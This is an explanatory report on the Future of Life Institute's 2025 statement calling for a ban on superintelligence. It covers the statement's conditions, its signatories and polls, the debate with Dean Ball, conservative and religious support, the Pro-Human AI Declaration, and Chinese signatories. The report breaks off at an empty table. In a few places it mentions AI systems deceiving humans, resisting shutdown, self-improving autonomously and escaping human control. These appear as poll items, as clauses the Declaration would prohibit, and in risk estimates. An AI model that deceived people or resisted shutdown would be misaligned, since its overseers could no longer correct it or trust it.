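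FLI's safety condition requires broad scientific consensus that development "will" be safe, which is stricter than consensus that it "can" be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a hurried company would use it. FLI did not specify which scientists count, how they would register their agreement, or how many could dissent from a broad consensus.

Public buy-in is a separate condition for lifting the prohibition, which would stay in place for as long as the public did not want superintelligence, even if every expert thought it safe. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained in the press release that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". But FLI did not specify which country's public would decide or how, for example by referendum, legislative vote or opinion poll.

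FLI also did not say whom the statement addressed or specify a compute threshold, a starting date or a means of enforcement. The 2023 letter had asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The omissions appear deliberate, since FLI wrote in the preamble that it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge exists when people hold a view and also know that others hold it. A senator who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet until she learns that admirals and Nobel laureates worry too.

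FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that he also wanted to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". The statement was therefore most likely addressed to the U.S. government, although FLI had not named it.

Supporters did not agree on what to call their demand. Stuart Russell, who had also signed in 2023, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Tegmark's description fits the statement better, because nobody could develop superintelligence until both conditions were met, even if those conditions were reasonable.

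### The signatories

Launch-day reports gave different totals. AFP reported more than 700 signatories, other outlets over 850, Nolan more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast more than 2,000. The reporters probably checked the list at different times, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000 by that evening. Three days later the total had passed 30,000, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a level the 2023 letter took months to reach. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* put the total at over 50,000. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave it as "almost 65,000" despite the title.

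Most people who signed did so while the story was in the news, and growth then nearly stopped. The counter stood at 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. It had risen by only about 6,400 in nine months, and if Ekō's names were added after October, fewer than 1,500 of those signatures came from anywhere else.

FLI recruited a wider range of famous people than in 2023. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The signatories included five Nobel laureates according to the press release, and eight according to the October newsletter. The five were Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, and Beatrice Fihn, who did not win the prize herself but led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Peace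 Prize in 2017.

Former officials were the more important addition, because critics find it harder to dismiss them as technologists with a private obsession. They included Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and several clergy also signed. Prince Harry and Meghan got most of the headlines. The entertainers who signed included Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose wife had sat on OpenAI's board.

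Gordon-Levitt's comment suggests that some signatories of the 2025 statement, like many signatories of the 2023 letter, were concerned about present harms. He wanted AI tools that cure diseases but objected to systems that "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent chatbots from doing either of the things he objected to.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, though the Future of Life Institute did not say how many. The only AI executives it named were Emad Mostaque, who had already left Stability AI, and Zhipu's Peng Zhang. Former insiders signed too, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. He recalled hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or people would not let it build it. He thought the Statement was basically common sense.

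### The companies and the White House

None of the heads of the leading American laboratories signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which did not require them to do anything. A month before the launch, Altman had said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, and Meta and OpenAI had both announced that they intended to build it. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter, did not sign either.

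O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press on launch day. Their silence did them little harm because the Statement names no company, so none of them had to turn Tegmark down in public.

The closest thing to a White House reaction came from Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI. He endorsed former White House adviser Dean Ball's attack on the Statement, which Krishnan called a "Stop AI" letter, as the blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A month earlier, Krishnan had argued that winning the AI race came down to market share and that the world should run on American chips and models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

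His label was predictable but inaccurate, because the signatories had not asked anyone to stop building ordinary AI. thezvi, who signed the Statement, regrets having welcomed the 2023 letter, because opponents have used it ever since to claim that anyone worried about future AI must want an immediate pause. He described the new text as narrower and argued that if Krishnan was right that human-level AI was not coming soon, any reasonable version of the ban would not restrict developers for years.

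### The poll published with it

FLI paired the Statement with a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It recruited them by text message and through a panel, weighted the answers to match the population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as scientific discovery, planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and designing better AI. They also read that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated possible benefits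 and risks as reasons for or against development.

The published figures on how superhuman AI should be developed split roughly as follows. The second, fourth and last rows come from subtraction, so rounding may shift them by a point or so.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
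| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, probably unsure | About 4% |

The first two rows add up to the 64% that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicised. FLI's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), explains that this figure combines people who want to wait for proof with people who never want the technology. The press release described all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them had chosen the stricter answer, that they never want it.

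Tegmark overstated the opposition when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached 95% by subtracting the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible. He therefore counted as opponents people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who would leave the matter to ordinary business, which is close to what companies were already doing. A fairer summary is that opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, 64% to 16%.

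Two other headline figures came from a different question, which asked people how they felt about several approaches to advanced AI. "Slow, heavily regulated" development won 73% support, with 12% against, and an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe won 64%. Respondents could support more than one approach, so at least 37% must have backed both. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among people who work in AI, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few agreed with two opposite policies. Pollsters call this acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with whatever is offered, and it probably inflates all the figures from that question.

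The survey's description of superhuman AI as something that might follow expert-level AI within weeks may have pushed answers towards caution. Few Americans had thought much about the subject beforehand. Rethink Priorities, a research group that ran an earlier poll on pausing AI, warned about demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the pollster wants, and about "pseudo-opinions" that people may form on the spot when a subject is this new.

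But surveys with other wordings have found similar majorities. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause on some kinds of AI development and 19% to 23% against. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported on a poll in which 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The share of opponents barely changes between these polls, but the share without an opinion varies more. FLI's long description may be why so few of its respondents were unsure.

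FLI also noted that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because full marks required agreeing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured how alarming people found AI. Self-described experts tended towards the opposite view.

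### Whether the term is too vague to ban

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became the Statement's most persistent critic. He debated Tegmark late in 2025, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contains the transcript. He mainly argued that superintelligence is a nebulous idea, that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any definition would cover things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, wrote better code and legal arguments than anyone, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. He said that in practice legislators would allow the next model and forbid the one after it because that one sounded too frightening.

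Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Governments make drug companies prove that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, and he wanted AI companies to prove the same about their systems to independent experts. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A ban on medicines that cause missing limbs would not have stopped a drug with a different side effect, so regulators ask for evidence about every drug. Tegmark greatly overstated the number of American victims, but the US regulator's refusal to approve thalidomide for sale supports his argument.

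Ball accepted that lawsuits can't deal with the largest risks, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. But he objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators check parts and procedures against standards that engineers worked out over decades, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that an aircraft will never crash. No such standards exist, he said, for a machine that can do almost anything. He also feared that threatened industries would capture a general AI regulator and use it to block models that eliminate jobs.

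Others defended the vagueness. Scott Alexander argued that people can usefully declare a goal before they agree on how to reach it. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to put into law. That is true, although legislators still had to settle an age and a list of jobs after the campaigners had won support for the principle.

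Ball also noticed that Tegmark had spent most of the debate defending a licensing system modelled on drug approval rather than the Statement itself. Tegmark's reply is a good defence of the Statement's safety condition, which such a system would cover, but not of its condition on public support, because regulators do not ask whether the public wants a new medicine before they approve it. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and a signatory, disliked the idea of a drug-style regulator and conceded that turning the Statement into policy would not be easy.

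### Whether anyone could ever meet the conditions

A reader of thezvi asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Ball also worried about the wording, because he couldn't see how safety research would proceed under a rule that forbade building superintelligence until somebody had shown it to be safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build it. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he assumed FLI had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

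The reader's historical claim is too sweeping. Scientists broadly agree that commercial flight is safe, and most of the public is happy to fly. But that trust came only after decades of use and many crashes, and Ball's case rests on the same sequence, in which people build a technology, learn from the damage and then write standards. Tegmark accepted that sequence for cars and fire but rejected it for hydrogen bombs and superintelligence, where he thinks one mistake would be too many. Anyone who agrees with him about the size of the danger has to accept that evidence of safety must come before superintelligence is built, even if that takes a very long time.

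thezvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the sensible standard was a risk low enough to accept. Tegmark gave a model for this in the debate. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate, he said, that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that sum because they understand how reactors fail. No one has a comparable method for AI, so the condition could not be met in 2025, but it is not impossible in principle.

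On public buy-in, FLI's own poll gives some reason to think the ban need not be permanent. Only 30% of respondents never wanted superhuman AI. The rest, about two-thirds, supported its development, would accept it once it was proven safe, or gave ambiguous or uncertain answers. FLI also did not say whether two-thirds would count as "strong" buy-in.

### Whether a ban needs a dangerous central authority

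Ball argued that the prohibition would give the bodies that already control armies and police a monopoly over the most powerful technology ever made, an outcome he thought its supporters should fear. Researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, he reasoned, so governments would have to license an official institution to do the work. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. In the debate he described a future in which a small group controls AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives.

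Several people replied that Ball had invented the institution. Simeon said that countries ban unsafe technologies all the time without concentrating power. Alexander asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. thezvi complained that Ball and Krishnan had left only two options, a race or a world government with unchecked power, and had then chosen the race.

Ball's argument depends on his claim that researchers must build superintelligence to study its safety. If they can learn enough from weaker systems, nobody needs a state laboratory, and there would not be one under MIRI's draft treaty. His fear would still partly apply, because governments would need a great deal of power to enforce that treaty. Without a prohibition, there is a similar danger, because a handful of companies would control the technology. In the poll, 65% of adults said the concentration of power in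 whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it.

Behind this dispute was a disagreement about how likely catastrophe was. Ball put the probability of doom at 0.01% when asked, though he later wrote that he had made the number up because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could keep releasing such systems without prior approval. Ball trusted that OpenAI or Google would hold back a model that looked able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would also have held back the drug if they had known what it did.

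Ball has changed his mind on evidence before. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the largest models, because he doubted that more training alone would produce models that could help make a biological weapon. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, he decided that the risk had risen, and in 2025 he supported a narrower California law, SB 53. He still would not accept a ban without a detailed account of how extinction would come about. He also had more to lose from a ban than Krishnan did, because it might well cover the machine he forecast for 2030 and was looking forward to.

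### Whether China would stop

Ball doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide ban and argued that without one, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Labenz rejected the idea that any regulation would let China win the race, but he admitted that a ban in one country alone would carry competitive risks that supporters can't dismiss. FLI had not said whether the United States should wait for other countries or act first.

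Tegmark called the China argument "complete baloney". He thought people were confusing two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military strength by building powerful tools that they control. In the other, they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He saw no benefit in winning the second race, and argued that a ban would end it while letting the first continue. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to forbid any machine that might overthrow it, and said it watched its AI companies more closely than the US government watched American ones.

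Tegmark's main evidence was an anecdote from Musk, who told him that in the spring of 2023 he had warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, to "a lot of long faces". Tegmark added that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. They were not the first, because China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. His point about the party's love of control is more persuasive, but it only supports his argument if Chinese leaders also believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If they thought they could control it, their desire for power would be a reason to build it first.

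Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, offered a more hopeful precedent, saying that Xi Jinping had personally asked to add to his last meeting with Joe Biden an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to use, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require both to give up something their companies were spending billions to build.

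Ball put less weight on China than many opponents of regulation in Washington did. He told Tegmark that he did not really know what losing the AI race would mean, and that Chinese dominance would be bad but was not his nightmare.

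## Conservative, populist and religious support for a ban

Dean Ball, a conservative who works on technology policy, attacked the 2025 Statement, but Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who reach far more conservative voters, signed it. Bannon was Donald Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017 and hosts the podcast *War Room*. Beck is a radio host and the founder of Blaze Media. Neither immediately answered a request for comment on launch day, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Beck explained his reasons on his own programme, but Bannon's must be inferred from interviews he gave before and after.

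### Why Bannon and Beck signed

Glenn Beck interviewed Max Tegmark of FLI within hours of the launch. In the transcript, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck told listeners that AI is nothing to fear as long as people remain its master, but that superintelligence would become "a master and not a tool". He also expected millions of jobs to change or disappear, and worried that people would let machines make their decisions for them.

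Beck had been saying such things for months. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he called 2025 the last year before "things get really weird", according to Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) reported that in December he proposed a constitutional amendment to permanently deny AI legal personhood. The amendment would prevent courts from granting AI rights but would not prohibit building it.

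Tegmark argued on the programme that societies can refuse a profitable technology, and gave human cloning as his example, a good choice for religious conservatives. Beck said that someone in China had done it anyway, and Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had imprisoned the scientist. They were probably thinking of He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos but did not clone anyone. His case shows that Beijing will punish a scientist for crossing such a line. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no government expected gene-edited babies to make it richer or stronger.

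Bannon talks more about the companies. In November 2025 he complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved more regulation than all of AI (RealAmericasVoice, 2025, *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*). He calls technology executives "oligarchs", as does Bernie Sanders. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he predicted that AI would soon eliminate the administrative and technical jobs people usually hold in their twenties, and said he admired what the Luddites had tried to do. He has also attacked Trump's promise to spend billions on AI infrastructure, calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*.

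Joe Allen, who became nationally known through Bannon's podcast, told several hundred people at a Baptist church that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI", the television station KION reported. He also said that AI preys on children from behind an innocent-looking screen. At a debate in Dallas, according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he complained that billionaires were making decisions for people like him without consulting them. He thought only government could stop them, which is an unusual conclusion for the American right.

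Bannon had made his own religious argument before the Statement. In *Steve Bannon calls on faithful Christians to 'get involved'*, a 2023 interview with a Catholic host, Westen, he listed AI with biological and chemical weapons as human inventions that could destroy life, and asked Christians what they were called to do about it. He said that in one test an AI had designed 47,000 potential biological weapons in minutes. He seems to have garbled a real experiment, in which a drug company's model proposed about 40,000 toxic chemicals in under six hours.

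Not all of these reasons support a ban on superintelligence. Existing models can do some entry-level office work and keep a lonely teenager talking all night, so a ban would do little about either problem. Distrust of the companies is a reason to regulate them. The argument for prohibition rests mainly on fear of losing control of AI and the belief that people should not build their own replacement. Blaze Media's magazine makes a similar division, placing water, electricity and jobs in a "material" theatre of the AI war and superintelligence in a "spiritual" one, where the question is whether people are creating a god.

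### The fight over state AI laws

Bannon had helped defeat the technology industry in Congress before he signed. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This clause became known as the AI "moratorium", a confusing name because the clause would have frozen regulation while leaving companies free to train any model they liked. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws.

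The clause's opponents were the same unusual mixture of people who would later sign FLI's documents. Democrats, unions and child-safety groups objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who defended their states' right to legislate. Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis pressed Republican senators to drop the clause. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

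That margin exaggerates the support for restricting AI. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and a senator could defend a state law on cloned voices without wanting any limit on AI training. The allies' task was also easier because they could block a bill without agreeing on what they wanted instead.

Trump tried again that autumn, demanding "one Federal Standard" on 18 November in place of 50 state regimes. He said that overregulation threatened growth and that some states wanted to force left-wing ideas into AI models, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). Congress again declined to override the states, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. By March 2026 he was offering critics some child-safety measures and protection from higher electricity bills, but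 his plan would still have overridden state regulation, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes.

### What religious leaders have asked for

The best-known religious signatories of the 2025 Statement include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, and the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders and Kim the National Association of Evangelicals. By signing, all three asked for a prohibition until FLI's two conditions are met, but they signed as individuals, not on behalf of the Vatican or any church.

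Moore and Kim also gave their reasons in FLI's press release, and their positions differ slightly. Moore wants developers to build powerful tools quickly, for instance to cure diseases, but thinks that creating superintelligent machines would be "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", as Hardin quotes him. He had drawn the same distinction in an open letter to Trump in May 2025. Kim objects to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open whether he would accept superintelligence under the right rules.

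The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has asked for much less. In June 2023 its delegates passed a resolution calling on leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with great care and to respect the unique place of human beings in creation, but they did not ask anyone to stop developing it. In 2019 the convention's policy arm had gathered evangelical leaders to sign a statement of principles denying that any machine could ever equal a human being in worth. That belief is a reason to refuse rights to machines, but it doesn't forbid building them. Someone who holds it might even find superintelligence less threatening, since no amount of intelligence would make a machine superior to a person in worth.

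In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, "Magnificent Humanity", a letter of formal teaching addressed primarily to the Catholic Church. Sanders quoted it to support his own bill in a column for *The Atlantic*, which the Ukrainian site inshe.tv summarised. In the quoted lines, Leo warns against an anti-human vision that reduces a person to data, a cog in a machine or a commodity, and teaches that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. In them he states a moral principle but does not call for a law, a treaty or a pause, so these lines are not enough to count him as a supporter of a ban.

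Taken literally, though, Leo's principle is stricter than FLI's Statement. Someone who believes that nothing should surpass humanity would object even to a superintelligence that met both of FLI's conditions. Moore's word "immoral" suggests that he may also object. Religious conservatives and AI safety researchers can therefore support the same prohibition today but disagree about when to end it.

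### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI brought these groups together in several workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans, where they approved a common text. FLI published the text on 4 March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings, covering human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies.

The Declaration's clause on superintelligence repeats the 2025 Statement with one small change. It requires scientific consensus that development "can be" done safely, rather than "will be", which makes the condition easier to meet. Nobody seems to have announced this as a concession, and it may have been an editing accident.

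Another clause, arguably tougher, would bar developers from designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The coalition set no condition for lifting this ban. Companies were already using AI to help build AI, so a strict reading of "autonomously self-improve" might restrict work going on in 2026, while the superintelligence clause concerns a machine that does not yet exist.

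Most of the coalition's other principles are more ordinary. They call for companies to label AI-generated content, test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users before release, and let people delete their personal data. Executives would be criminally liable in some cases of catastrophic harm. The clauses on family, faith communities and free speech address conservative concerns, as does a ban on legal personhood for AI like the one Beck had proposed. Clauses against monopolies and bailouts, and one on sharing the wealth that AI creates, address concerns on the left.

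The backers were as mixed as the text. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim alongside Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The organisations included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and, on the left, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human nature. Sanders made the same accusation against technology billionaires in his column.

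The list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* later grew to 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose company had set up a team in November 2025 to work on what he calls humanist superintelligence. He could sign because signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not prove support for any particular clause, including the prohibition.

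The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, was even more careful. It published a separate statement that endorses the spirit of the principles and the five headings but does not mention superintelligence. The statement adds eight demands on bargaining rights, copyright, training and similar subjects.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

FLI gathered the coalition again on 15 September 2026 for the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day meeting in Washington. Nearly 300 people came, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). They included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, clergy of several denominations, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Sanders spoke, followed by Bannon.

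Sanders and Bannon agreed about who was to blame. Sanders accused Congress of inaction under both parties and told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want serious guardrails. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about almost everything that should follow. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers," wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge and to remove every Chinese national from American laboratories.

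The next day he explained his position more fully in NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He wanted immediate executive action, followed by legislation and perhaps an agency like the old Atomic Energy Commission, but he did not want to halt American AI development. He argued that China was the country to "shut down", and that Washington could then take its time over regulation at home.

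This plan depends on Bannon's claim that China gets everything it needs from the United States. American suppliers matter a great deal for advanced chips, but Chinese companies design their own models, and cutting them off would probably delay them rather than stop them. Expelling Chinese researchers could even help those companies, because the researchers would take their expertise to the laboratories he wants to quarantine. NPR cited a Carnegie Endowment study which found that, of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later.

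Bannon's view can be reconciled with his signature on the 2025 Statement, since a country can keep building AI without building superintelligence. It is much harder to reconcile with MIRI's draft treaty, which would give China a veto and allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A nationalist might see this as a worse surrender of sovereignty than the race itself.

The populist right's specific requests to Trump have been for government approval of new models. In May 2026 more than 60 of his allies asked him to require testing and approval before release, in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bannon said the letter took the campaign to the "next level". Such a rule would restrict release but not training.

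A week after the Assembly, FLI's demands looked somewhat closer to Bannon's than to Sanders's. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold companies and executives liable for harm, and shut out firms that could not meet basic safety requirements. He called for a halt only to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

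### The conservative case against a ban

The day before the Assembly, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but wanted companies to police safety themselves. He warned that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium.

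Trump made the same argument at the United Nations on 22 September, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was well ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his remark about a hoax, because if superintelligence is powerful enough to settle the contest between the two largest economies, it matters very much whether anyone can control it. Johnson's version is more consistent, because he could accept that the risk is real and still believe that a Chinese lead would be worse. A treaty binding both countries would address that concern, unlike a ban in the United States alone.

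Technology investors have influenced the White House in the same direction. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, summarised a correspondent's account of four coalitions competing for the president's attention that January. The investor Marc Andreessen led the coalition that wanted faster development, and the other three, including a national-security group and populists worried about jobs, had united against it. Even so, Axios found in May that most people in the White House still wanted light regulation and fewer state laws, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

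In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to bring about regulation that would hurt start-ups. Bannon shares much of this suspicion. He told NPR that the largest laboratories might want rules as a "moat" against competitors, and might shift their financial risk onto the public. But while Sacks concluded that the government should regulate less, Bannon concluded that it should write the rules without the companies' help.

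Other opponents on the right have been ruder. According to Sanders, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, responded to the encyclical by calling the pope an agent of the Chinese communists. Curtis Yarvin, a writer popular on the new right, said in Dallas that Silicon Valley's engineers were just "high on their own supply". Neither remark is much of an argument, though Yarvin's resembles what Emily Bender said about hype from the left in 2023.

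### Polls and Republican votes

Republican voters are closer to Bannon than to Trump on whether to regulate AI. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute publicised in October 2025, 70% of Republicans considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important, almost the same share as among voters overall. But oversight is milder than a pause, and someone who only wants the federal government to check chatbots for child safety could have given the same answer.

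FLI's poll for the Declaration came closer to the question. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Respondents also preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, to fast and lightly regulated AI, by 80% to 10%. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) says that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. That format inflates the majority, because few people will choose the alternative to "humans in charge", and those who wanted modest regulation had no option that matched their view.

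Evidence about religion is much thinner. FLI weighted this sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by faith, so it is a poor guide to what churchgoers think. The signatures of Moore and Kim show that some evangelical leaders support a prohibition, but little is known about whether their congregations agree or have thought about it.

No Republican member of Congress appears to have backed a bill to pause or prohibit frontier AI. Roll Call named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors when they unveiled such a bill on 23 September. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Josh Hawley of Missouri has probably gone furthest among Republican senators, with a 2025 bill that would make developers submit advanced models to federal evaluation before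 releasing them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI companions and on training for crisis counsellors.

Bannon and Beck risk little by breaking with Trump on AI, since they hold no office and their audiences already distrust Silicon Valley. A Republican in Congress who did the same would risk a primary challenge and would have to support a bill written by Bernie Sanders.

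## Chinese scientists and institutions

Americans debating a pause usually bring up China. Tegmark, Ball and Bannon each made claims about what the Chinese government would accept, largely without evidence from Beijing. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including some who advise the government, have signed the same documents as their Western colleagues. The government has called for international rules and for people to stay in control of AI, but no Chinese official body appears to have endorsed a pause in frontier training or a ban on superintelligence.

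### Which scientists signed

Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). FLI had trouble verifying signatures that spring, but Zeng's fits what he has said since. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that humans had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades.

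Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that May. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor there. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology in English, mentioned the three in its headline, *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), though they were only three of the more than 370 signatories. It reported the warning without disputing it.

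The 2025 Statement had a more famous signatory, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Future of Life Institute named him and Zhang Peng of Zhipu among the signatories, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also named Zhang Ya-Qin. There is no good evidence that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar often mentioned alongside them, signed any of the three documents. He has signed several joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

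In the table, a dash means only that good evidence of a signature is lacking.

| Name | Main post | 2023 letter | Statement on AI Risk | 2025 Statement | Dialogue statements signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
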